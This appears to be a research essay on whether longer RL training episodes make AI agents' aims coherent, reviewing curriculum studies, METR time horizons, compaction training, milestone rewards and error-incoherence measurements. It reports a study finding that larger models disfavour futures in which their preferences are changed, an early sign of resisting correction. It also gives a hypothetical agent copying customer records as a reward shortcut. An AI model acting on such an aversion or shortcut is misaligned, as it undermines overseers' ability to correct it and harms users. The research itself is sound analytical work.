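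As the cap rose, the agent first learned short routes and later learned to back out of dead ends. In one task, it had to find the baking temperature of an apple pie with good reviews. Early in training it kept returning to the first recipe it had found, but later it tried several until one met all the conditions. Even the finished agent could lose track of a goal within a few lines. In one run, it had to find a GitHub project from 2022. It wrote that the project it had found was from 2021 and so did not qualify, then submitted it anyway.

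Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, lengthened the reasoning inside a single reply instead. They chained simple school mathematics problems together so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the money still missing for the wallet determines how many pages somebody writes in a letter. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, earned a reward only for the final answer. The researchers compared a curriculum that lengthened the chains from one problem to five with three alternatives that used the same amount of computing. The figures are percentages of chains solved:

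| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

If errors on the separate problems were independent, a model that solves 82.8 per cent of single problems would solve 68.5 per cent of two-problem chains. The untrained model solved about half that many, and training on single problems hardly helped. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain requires skills of its own, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They write the probability that everything is still correct after step j as

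sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁

where p is the model's reliability on a single problem and σⱼ is its reliability at handling the dependence on earlier steps. In their account, training on single problems raises p and leaves σⱼ almost unchanged.

This gap resembles the one in the two-stage example. Shared weights could have closed it by carrying what the model learned from single problems over to chains, but here they narrowed it only slightly.

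The formula also explains why practising only the longest chains works badly. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each step right, it would complete a ten-step chain on average once in 1,024 attempts, and every failure would receive the same reward of zero. In a simplified model, Motwani and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length when training starts at full length, but only linearly with a curriculum.

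The curriculum also improved performance on problems unlike those used in training. Accuracy on a set of propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, whereas training on single problems lowered it to 12.4. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent. Practice on long dependent chains can therefore change how a model works on unrelated material, but the skill that transfers is carrying results forward. A model could excel at this and still encourage a risky investment when one user sounds excited and warn against it when another sounds worried.

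### Success and persistence in imitation learning

The most detailed record of how an agent's conduct changes with training length comes from imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia used an existing Nvidia dataset of about 59,400 completed sessions in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked at a command line. They trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the teacher's actions, cutting off each session after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of the teacher's output. They then gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench:

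| Cutoff in tokens | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Successes that followed a command error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time in hours | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

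Both success and repeatability improve as training episodes lengthen to 12,000 tokens, then level off. Total successes barely changed between the 12,000-token and 16,000-token models, but 11 tasks improved and 13 got worse, with 18 successes gained and 19 lost. The number of fragile tasks, which a model solves only once or twice in eight attempts, fell from 12 to 9, so the 16,000-token model solved some tasks more reliably but no longer solved others at all.

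Successes that followed an error rose from 61 at the shortest cutoff to 83 at the longest, but this is not clear evidence of greater persistence, because the models were solving more tasks of every kind. The share of successes that followed an error was 78 per cent at the shortest cutoff and 75 per cent at the longest. Individual tasks that can't be solved without recovering from an error are better evidence. One requires the agent to modernise an old Fortran build, which has to fail before the agent can repair it. The four models solved it in 2, 3, 3 and 7 of eight attempts. Dang and colleagues treat a difference of one or two attempts as noise, but the jump from 3 to 7 is larger than that.

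Persistence also hurt performance on some tasks. On a web-scraping task, the 8,000-token model succeeded every time, but the 16,000-token model succeeded only five times out of eight. In its failed runs, the 16,000-token model often had a working script, noticed a small formatting fault, and then either kept making the same correction or broke the script. On a task in the text editor Vim, the average run grew from 13 turns with the 8,000-token model to 23 with the 16,000-token model, while successes fell from five to three.

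These results cannot test the argument about gradients, because in imitation learning an action's consequences do not affect the training signal it receives. The training loss adds up how unlikely the student finds each of the teacher's tokens, so the student learns to copy the action at token 3,000 whatever it led to at token 15,000. A later cutoff gives the student more of the session to copy, including stretches where the teacher repairs a failed first attempt. A student that rarely sees repairs will be worse at persisting.

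The longest setting also took five times as much training as the shortest, so some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than length. Staged training offers slight evidence of this. Dang and colleagues trained the 8,000-token model further on all the eligible longer sessions, up to 16,000 tokens, and it reached 123 successful attempts, compared with 110 for the model trained at 16,000 from the start. The length itself therefore did not limit models to 110 successes. The staged model made extra passes over the long sessions, so its gain could come from either the order or the amount of training.

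Repeatability also does not imply steady aims. All eight attempts at a task used the same instructions, with the same wording, apparent user and stakes, so the results do not show whether changing any of these would have changed an agent's aims.

### Coherent preferences in models of the chatbot era

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found considerable consistency in the preferences of models from the years of single-reply training, which suggests that short episodes are not the main obstacle to steady preferences. The study tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model was shown two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed to answer only "A" or "B".

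The researchers asked each question in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a model in which the utility of an outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the two means are one combined standard deviation apart, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. When utilities fitted in this way predict a model's other choices well, those choices look like the work of an agent with a single ranking.

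The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

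The models tested include GPT-4o, which dates from a period when a training episode was usually one reply, so longer episodes can hardly explain the trend. Limited ability is a better explanation, because if it causes inconsistency, more capable models should be more consistent even when trained on short episodes. Overlapping pretraining data may also contribute. More capable models gave more similar rankings, even across model families, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap is the reason.

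The result is weaker evidence about steady aims than it first appears, because the basic questions all used one template and so tested whether a model's preferences fit together in a single setting. A model could give perfectly transitive answers under one system prompt and opposite but equally transitive answers under another. The method also averages answers over both orders of the options before measuring coherence, which hides the effect of order. If a model always picks the first option, the method records it as indifferent. However, the larger models were also more consistent between the two orders, so they depended less on this one trivial feature of the context.

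Changing the kind of question appears to matter more. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They take the forced choices to reveal its real values, but the difference between the model's answers could equally be another case of context-dependent behaviour.

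Mazeika and colleagues' test of patience raises a similar difficulty. They offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a payment's value drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly as the delay grows. They read this as a sign that models give considerable weight to the future, but hyperbolic discounting is also the textbook case of preferences that reverse as time passes.

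Suppose an agent values a payment due in n months at its amount divided by 1 + n/2. It will take $1,000 today over $1,300 next month, because it values the later payment at only about $867. But it prefers $1,300 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, valuing them at about $173 and $143. After twelve months, it will switch and take the $1,000. Its choices on any one day all follow the same formula, but its preferences aren't stable enough over time for it to pursue a distant goal.

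Mazeika and colleagues also measured corrigibility. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and asked the model to rank those futures. Larger models showed a stronger link between how strongly they held a preference and how low they ranked a future that reversed it. The researchers caution that this does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. It does suggest that an aversion to such changes can appear in a model's stated preferences before the model has been trained on long episodes.

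### Character training that stays narrow

Evidence on the other side comes from models that behave inconsistently even though developers now train on long tasks. In mid-2025, MIRI guessed in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* (If Anyone Builds It) that a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" drove the models of the time. Well over a year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. When Anthropic's interpretability team investigates misconduct, the main question is often which contextual factors drove the model's decisions.

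Lindsey's observation is evidence against the idea that long episodes have already given models one steady character, but weaker evidence against the narrower idea that they make an agent steady within a run. Long episodes have been common in coding, and if character training uses mostly short conversations, the two may have had little influence on each other. The observation also doesn't include a figure for how narrow the effects are, or a comparison with what they would have been without long agentic training.

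Other work at Anthropic suggests that narrowness depends heavily on what the training material contains. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough to change Claude's conduct in situations unlike the training examples. Three other kinds of material generalised better: documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave; fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably; and simple conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. None of these is a long agentic task. The researchers had the impression that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone.

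Narrow training can also make a model behave worse in many contexts. Anthropic cites emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to write insecure code can have this effect. If narrow training sometimes changes a model's whole character and sometimes only part of it, episode length cannot always determine which happens.

### What share belongs to episode length

We can be fairly confident that episode length explains part of how agents behave within a task. Training with a short cap on episode length taught Shen and colleagues' agents to stop early, though a shortage of successful attempts may have contributed. Motwani and colleagues' model did not learn what it needed for chains of problems by training on single ones. The experiments don't support any estimate of how much episode length contributes to changes of aim between prompts, because none of them gave its trained models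 the same underlying choice in different settings and compared the answers.

Episode length probably accounts for much less than all context-dependent behaviour. The cheese-preference models learned different things from identical examples depending on which documents came earlier, and a system prompt can shift a model's persona without any training. Episode length may still strongly affect whether such differences survive later training.

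There may also be no single percentage that is due to episode length, because the causes can interact. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 40 per cent of paired prompts. Longer training episodes alone would reduce this to 35 per cent, giving the model a record of its past choices would also reduce it to 35 per cent, and doing both would reduce it to 15 per cent. Longer episodes would then remove 5 percentage points if the model has no record and 20 if it has one, so neither figure describes the effect of episode length in general.

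A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same coding jobs, with the same graders and number of attempts. One copy would receive a separate score for each stage, and the other a joint score for the whole job. The experimenters would then start fresh runs, vary the wording and the apparent user, and count how often each copy changed its choice. The difference may be small, because in the two-stage example the model that could see its earlier choice learned to match it within a job but not from one job to the next.

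## How training episodes have been lengthened since 2024

Developers have moved from scoring single replies in training to scoring long stretches of agent work. The best-known figures for this change measure how long a person would need to do a task, not how long training episodes last. A model reported to do a week's work may run for much less than a week, and a single reward in its training may have covered an even shorter period.

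### Four lengths of one task

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to replace the payment system of an online shop, a job that would take a contractor new to the code about 12 hours. The agent finishes in three hours, using 200 turns and 400,000 tokens. That speed is plausible because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a copy of this agent did the same job in training and was scored only by tests on the finished shop, that score would cover all 200 turns. Developers could reduce this to 20 turns per score by dividing the job into ten equal parts and scoring each one separately.

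| Length | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | The hours a person would need | 12 hours |
| Running time | The hours the agent takes | 3 hours |
| Rollout size | The tokens or actions in one attempt | 400,000 tokens, 200 turns |
| Credited span | The stretch of work that one reward covers | 200 turns, or 20 |

These lengths can change independently. An agent that watches a data job overnight might run for eight hours and take only 30 actions. A faster computer shortens the running time without changing the other three lengths. The credited span matters most for the hypothesis about coherence, because it sets the incentivized episode. The public also knows least about this length.

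### The growth in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures human time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the probability p of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

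log(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more able model has a higher α, and β determines how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which both sides equal zero, so log₂ t = α/β.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to METR data cited by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the update's main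 result, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a human about one work week. This is between Cotra's two guesses for the end of the year, 24 hours (made in January) and more than 100 hours (made in March). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The horizon has also been growing faster. The forum writer ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days over the longer run. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for November 2026. The horizon grows about fourfold in a year at the 2024 rate and about tenfold at the latest rate.

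The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once, leaving few that could show its limits. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. The November update adds much longer tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January, after an earlier enlargement of the suite, most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals.

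Human times are uncertain too, because some contractors fail and some tasks have only an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gives its hardest tasks to its best contractors, it understates how long those tasks would take an average contractor. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from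 METR.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, ask whether equal jumps in the horizon represent equal gains in ability. In METR's formula, each doubling of the human time t makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They replace log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), fitted to 26 models and 228 tasks. The curve is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is barely harder than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes therefore takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Their versions predict held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 scores they use.

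The criticism mainly concerns the period when horizons were in that range of minutes. It makes the early part of METR's chart look less impressive but barely affects the part since GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. Past that point, which includes a work-week horizon, the curve could turn flat or steep again.

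A time horizon is also weak evidence of coherence within a run. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at four-hour tasks may have an even chance of losing coherence on each task, or it may always complete half of the tasks and never complete the others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a 2026 reanalysis, argues that repeated runs can show how the risk of failure builds up during a task, but time-horizon curves cannot. In METR's own figures, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian find that 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Much of the increase in time horizons therefore reflects a larger set of tasks that a model can do at all.

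### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on the work that their staff delegate to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with a METR-style estimate of the longest tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability on 1 September 2026. The estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal figures are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

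Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches the models, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The METR-style numbers are also converted from another index of model ability, not measured directly by METR. But a factor of 33 is probably too large for conversion errors to explain.

The kind of work probably explains more of it. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation, and the result may pass every test and still be useless. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. Its human times are also for people new to the project. An engineer who knows the code could finish METR's two-hour task faster, so the same work would count as shorter if a company timed its own staff.

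The 80 per cent threshold is also sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of requests fail regardless of length, perhaps because the agent lacks access to the right files, it must succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. That can make the horizon very short even if the agent handles many long jobs well. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

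OpenAI's figure and METR's both describe what a trained model can finish, so neither a 12-minute internal horizon nor a 40-hour horizon shows that a model was trained on episodes of that length. Better pretraining could lengthen both horizons without any change in the training episodes.

### What developers disclose about training episodes

Figures on how long agents run are easier to find than figures on the length of training episodes, but they mostly concern deployment. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent work per eight-hour human workday. That total could come from three agents working all day or fifty working for half an hour each, so it doesn't show how long any one agent ran. Cotra mentions agents that have built a web browser and a C compiler,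 projects that would take a person weeks or months. The agents did this work in deployment too, and the models may never have been trained on episodes that long.

Evidence about training comes mainly from technical papers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes longer episodes than InstructGPT's single replies or the 64-turn SWE-bench set-up. Composer 2 is the coding model in Cursor's code editor, built on the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor trains it in the same harness that customers use, on tasks meant to resemble their requests, and lets an attempt continue after it exceeds the context window. On long tasks the agent may make hundreds of tool calls.

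Cursor also lengthened the typical rollout as training went on. In the later stages, it picked harder tasks more often, judging difficulty partly by how many turns and reasoning tokens the model's attempts took. Since 2024, then, at least some companies have both raised the maximum episode length and made long episodes a larger share of training.

Some of Cursor's rewards relate directly to consistency. For example, the model loses points for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. This favours an agent that carries out its stated plan, at least until the end of the job. Short episodes could use this penalty too, but the model can write a plan at turn 5 and forget it by turn 150 only if the episode is long.

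It is hard to say how much the added training contributed to METR's trend. ryan_greenblatt thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Companies did increase it greatly, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Progress that year was faster than before, but there was no sudden jump.

### Training past the context window

When a task is too long for the context window, developers can include compaction in the training episode, so that the final score reflects the model's summaries as well as the rest of its work.

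In the payment system example, the agent begins with the instructions, reads the shop's code, and makes its first changes. When the window is nearly full, it writes a summary, perhaps 2,000 tokens long, of which files it has changed, which approach failed, and what remains to do. The harness then clears the window and gives the agent the original instructions and the summary. The agent works until the window fills again, writes another summary, and continues from that one. After the last stretch, the harness runs the tests and assigns a score.

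The training algorithm treats the whole chain as a single rollout. Let x be the instructions, yₖ what the model writes while working in stretch k, and zₖ the summary at the end of it. The context at the start of the first stretch is c₁ = x, and each later stretch starts from cₖ₊₁ = (x, zₖ). With a final reward R and a baseline b, the gradient is

∇J = E[(R − b) · Σₖ (∇log π(yₖ|cₖ) + ∇log π(zₖ|cₖ, yₖ))]

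where the summary term is missing for the last stretch, and the outputs of tools appear only as context because the model did not write them. This is the policy-gradient formula for an ordinary episode with one addition. Writing a summary is now an action, and it earns credit from everything that happens after it.

Suppose the model attempts the job four times and the tests pass in two. The average score is 0.5, so each token in the successful attempts gets a weight of +0.5 and each token in the failed ones gets −0.5. In one failed attempt, the first summary did not mention that the shop stores prices in pence, so the agent later treated them as pounds and charged customers in the test a hundred times too much. Training makes that summary less likely. If the episode had ended when the context window filled, the summary would not have lowered the model's score, because the pricing error came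 afterwards.

Cursor uses this arrangement for Composer 2 and applies the final reward to all the tokens the model produced in the chain. On hard tasks the model often summarizes several times. Cursor finds that summaries trained this way consistently lead to fewer errors and use far fewer tokens than a separate compaction step with its own prompt. The finished model scored 61.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. We cannot tell from these scores how much the summaries contributed, because Composer 2 also had further pretraining on code and many other changes.

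CompactionRL, a method from July 2026, gives a closer comparison. It also trains the work and the summaries together, but it tries to be more exact about credit. A second network, the critic, predicts the final score from the agent's current state. For each action, training compares the prediction before it with the prediction after it, adding any reward received in between:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

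If the critic predicts 0.6 before a summary and 0.3 when the agent resumes from it, the difference is −0.3, which makes the summary a likely cause of trouble. Generalized advantage estimation, a standard technique, then scores an action by adding its own difference to those that follow, giving later ones progressively less weight. CompactionRL continues this sum across the boundaries between stretches. It also gives each token equal weight in the loss. If it averaged within each stretch first, a token in a stretch of 10,000 tokens would count ten times as much as one in a stretch of 100,000.

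The results for two open models, as percentages of tasks solved on the first attempt, are:

| Model | Benchmark | Base model | With CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) | SWE-bench Verified | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) | SWE-bench Verified | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 20.2 |

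The base version of GLM-4.5-Air could already summarize its history during the test, so the ability to continue past the context window cannot explain the trained version's gain. Extra reinforcement learning of any kind may still account for some of it. Assigning credit across compactions has since moved beyond experiments on small models and was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

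This training rewards the model for writing down what it is trying to do and acting on what it reads, so it encourages the model to follow a record more than to develop a fixed disposition.

### Why long episodes teach slowly

A long episode uses a great deal of computing to produce one score. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the problem in terms of information. A result of pass or fail carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when the two outcomes are equally likely. For a success rate p, the information in the result is

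H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

which is 1 bit at 50 per cent, 0.47 at 10 per cent and 0.08 at 1 per cent. An agent that spends 131,000 tokens on an attempt therefore gets at most one bit for all of them. A pass or fail score on a 500-token reply also gives at most one bit, which works out at about 260 times as much per token.

Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. The GPT-2 model in Wu and colleagues' experiments had a loss of 3.28, or about 4.7 bits per token, so 131,000 tokens of text would contain some 600,000 bits it failed to predict. Much of that information is of little use, such as whether a writer chose "big" or "large". One bit about whether a payment system works may be more useful than thousands about wording, and a model that can already program may need only a small correction. Ord's argument therefore explains why long episodes are expensive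 better than it predicts how much a model can learn from them, and horizons have kept growing despite the problem he describes.

Comparing attempts in groups makes the shortage worse on hard tasks. If a method compares eight attempts at each task and the model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 43 per cent of groups. Every score in such a group equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from about a million tokens of work. At a success rate of 1 per cent, this happens in 92 per cent of groups.

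A useful score must also be applied to the right actions. For example, an agent might do a 64-turn job in which it chooses between two options with equal probability at each turn, and only one of the 64 choices affects the result. The agent earns 1 if it gets that choice right and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0.5, the policy-gradient formula pushes the decisive choice 0.25 units in the right direction after every attempt. It also pushes each of the other 63 choices 0.25 units in a random direction, because the formula does not identify which turn mattered.

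After 100 attempts, the decisive choice has moved 25 units. Each of the others has typically drifted by 2.5, and their combined drift is 2.5 × √63, or about 20. In a job of 640 turns, the combined drift would be about 63, more than twice the useful movement. To restore the original ratio of useful movement to drift, the developers would need ten times as many attempts, each ten times as long. Shen and colleagues had the same problem when their web agent learned to click at random from successful 20-action episodes.

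Long rollouts are also awkward to run because the model's weights may change before they finish, and training is most reliable on rollouts from the current version of the model. Cursor loads new weights into its agents while they are working, so that at least the later part of each rollout comes from a recent version.

### Shorter credit for longer tasks

Milestone rewards address both problems. Developers choose checkable intermediate results, such as reproducing a bug, and reward the agent when it reaches one. Suppose the decisive choice in the 64-turn job comes within the first 16 turns, and a check after turn 16 detects whether it was right. The reward from that check cannot affect how training scores turns 17 to 64, because they come later. The drift after 100 attempts falls from about 20 units to about 10, and the agent gets a result after a quarter of the work. BEACON is one method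 of milestone-guided training.

Milestone rewards shorten the incentivized episode if developers score early actions without counting later rewards. For example, a job might have milestones worth m₁, m₂ and m₃ and a final reward R. If training scores actions before the first milestone by m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + R, the agent gets earlier feedback, but the final result still affects the score of those actions. If training scores them by m₁ alone, the incentivized episode ends at the first milestone, even though the agent keeps working for hours.

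In the payment job, the first milestone might be charging a test card with the new code. An agent could reach it fastest by copying the shop's customer records into a temporary file, but doing so later breaks the refunds. Training discourages the copying if the agent's score for the first part includes R, but not if the score is m₁ alone, as in the two-stage example. A developer who added milestones only to speed up learning might shorten the incentivized episode unintentionally, while some safety researchers would shorten it on purpose.

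Dividing a project among several agents raises the same issue. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because each can be solved independently. Cotra argues that much long human work is also easier to divide than it looks. Debugging a single failing test cannot usefully be split up, but a month of software development divides fairly well into smaller jobs, and a year of it almost always does. If that is right, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size by passing written records to other agents.

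Such agents could train only on their separate jobs, never on the whole project as one episode. But an agent can also be scored on results that arrive after it stops working. Suppose one agent spends 20 minutes writing the refund code, and the tests of the whole shop run two days later. If developers use those test results to score the refund code, the agent's rollout lasts 20 minutes but its incentivized episode lasts two days. So we can't determine how far ahead training has taught an agent to look just from the length of the project or of the agent's own run.

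Horizon reduction goes about the problem from another side, by lowering the number of decisions that stand between the start of a task and its reward. An agent can do this by combining several steps into one action. If the 64 turns became 16, the drift in the example would fall by half. Composer 2's training encourages something similar through a penalty on long rollouts:

C(x) = ((1+kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

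Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = ½, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while going from 99 units to 102 adds only 0.3. The penalty therefore encourages brevity most strongly on easy tasks and still allows the agent to keep working on hard ones. Cursor reports that the model learned from this penalty to make several tool calls at once.

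Making fewer decisions does not necessarily bring the reward sooner, however. An agent that replaces the payment system in 16 large steps is still scored when the shop is finished, and its first step still has to work with its last. Horizon reduction shortens the stretch of work that each reward covers only when developers also give rewards earlier, for instance by training on one part of the job at a time.

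Cotra doubts that dividing projects up will work completely, because people on a team rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that written tickets do not capture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. The agents that carry out the parts could then have short incentivized episodes, but the agent that plans the division would need a long one if its developers wanted to reward it for how the project turned out.

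## Whether agents stay consistent over long runs

An agent that works for hours may end up pursuing a different goal from the one it started with. To test this, some researchers give a model the same task many times and compare the results, while others follow a single run and look for the point where it goes wrong. The best-known study, *The Hot Mess of AI*, compares repeated runs.

### The share of error that varies between runs

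Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that fails makes the same mistake each time or a different one. They gave a fixed model each task about 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average result, and variance is the scatter of the individual results around that average. The measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over all tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 when the model fails in the same way every time, and 1 when all the error is scatter around a correct average.

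On coding tasks, each test of the model's code counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a test passes in a fraction q of the runs, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)², and its variance is q(1 − q). Suppose three agents each attempt the same bug fix ten times, and two tests check every attempt:

| Agent | Test 1 passes | Test 2 passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
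| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Incoherence here means the chance that an agent, when run again, passes a test picked at random from those it failed. It is 0% for agent A and 90% for agent C.

Agent C fails a fifth as many tests as agent B, yet it scores as more incoherent. Critics of the study object to this, and one asks why incoherence should reassure anybody if a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent despite rarely being wrong. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replies that such a model would put us in a much better position, because any goal it pursued that nobody had trained into it would change between runs and over time. He makes an exception for models whose training directly rewarded the wrong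 goal. But he assumes that a model's goals show up in its errors on the measured tasks, and we learn little about agent C's goals from the few tests it fails.

### Longer attempts and larger models

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, SWE-bench coding tasks, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, and found that errors became more incoherent with length in every setting.

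Task difficulty cannot fully explain this finding, which some critics call obvious because harder tasks take longer and lead to more mistakes. On the coding measure, more mistakes do not necessarily mean more incoherence. If a test's pass rate falls from 50 to 10 per cent, its incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The researchers also compared attempts at the same task, split at the median length. The longer attempts scored about the same as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

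Incoherence may still cause longer runs rather than result from them, since an agent that has gone wrong will take more steps. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget leaves room to notice and undo mistakes. Averaging the answers from several attempts also helped, with variance falling in proportion to the number of attempts. But an agent can't use averaging to fix an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's database.

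The results for model size are less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

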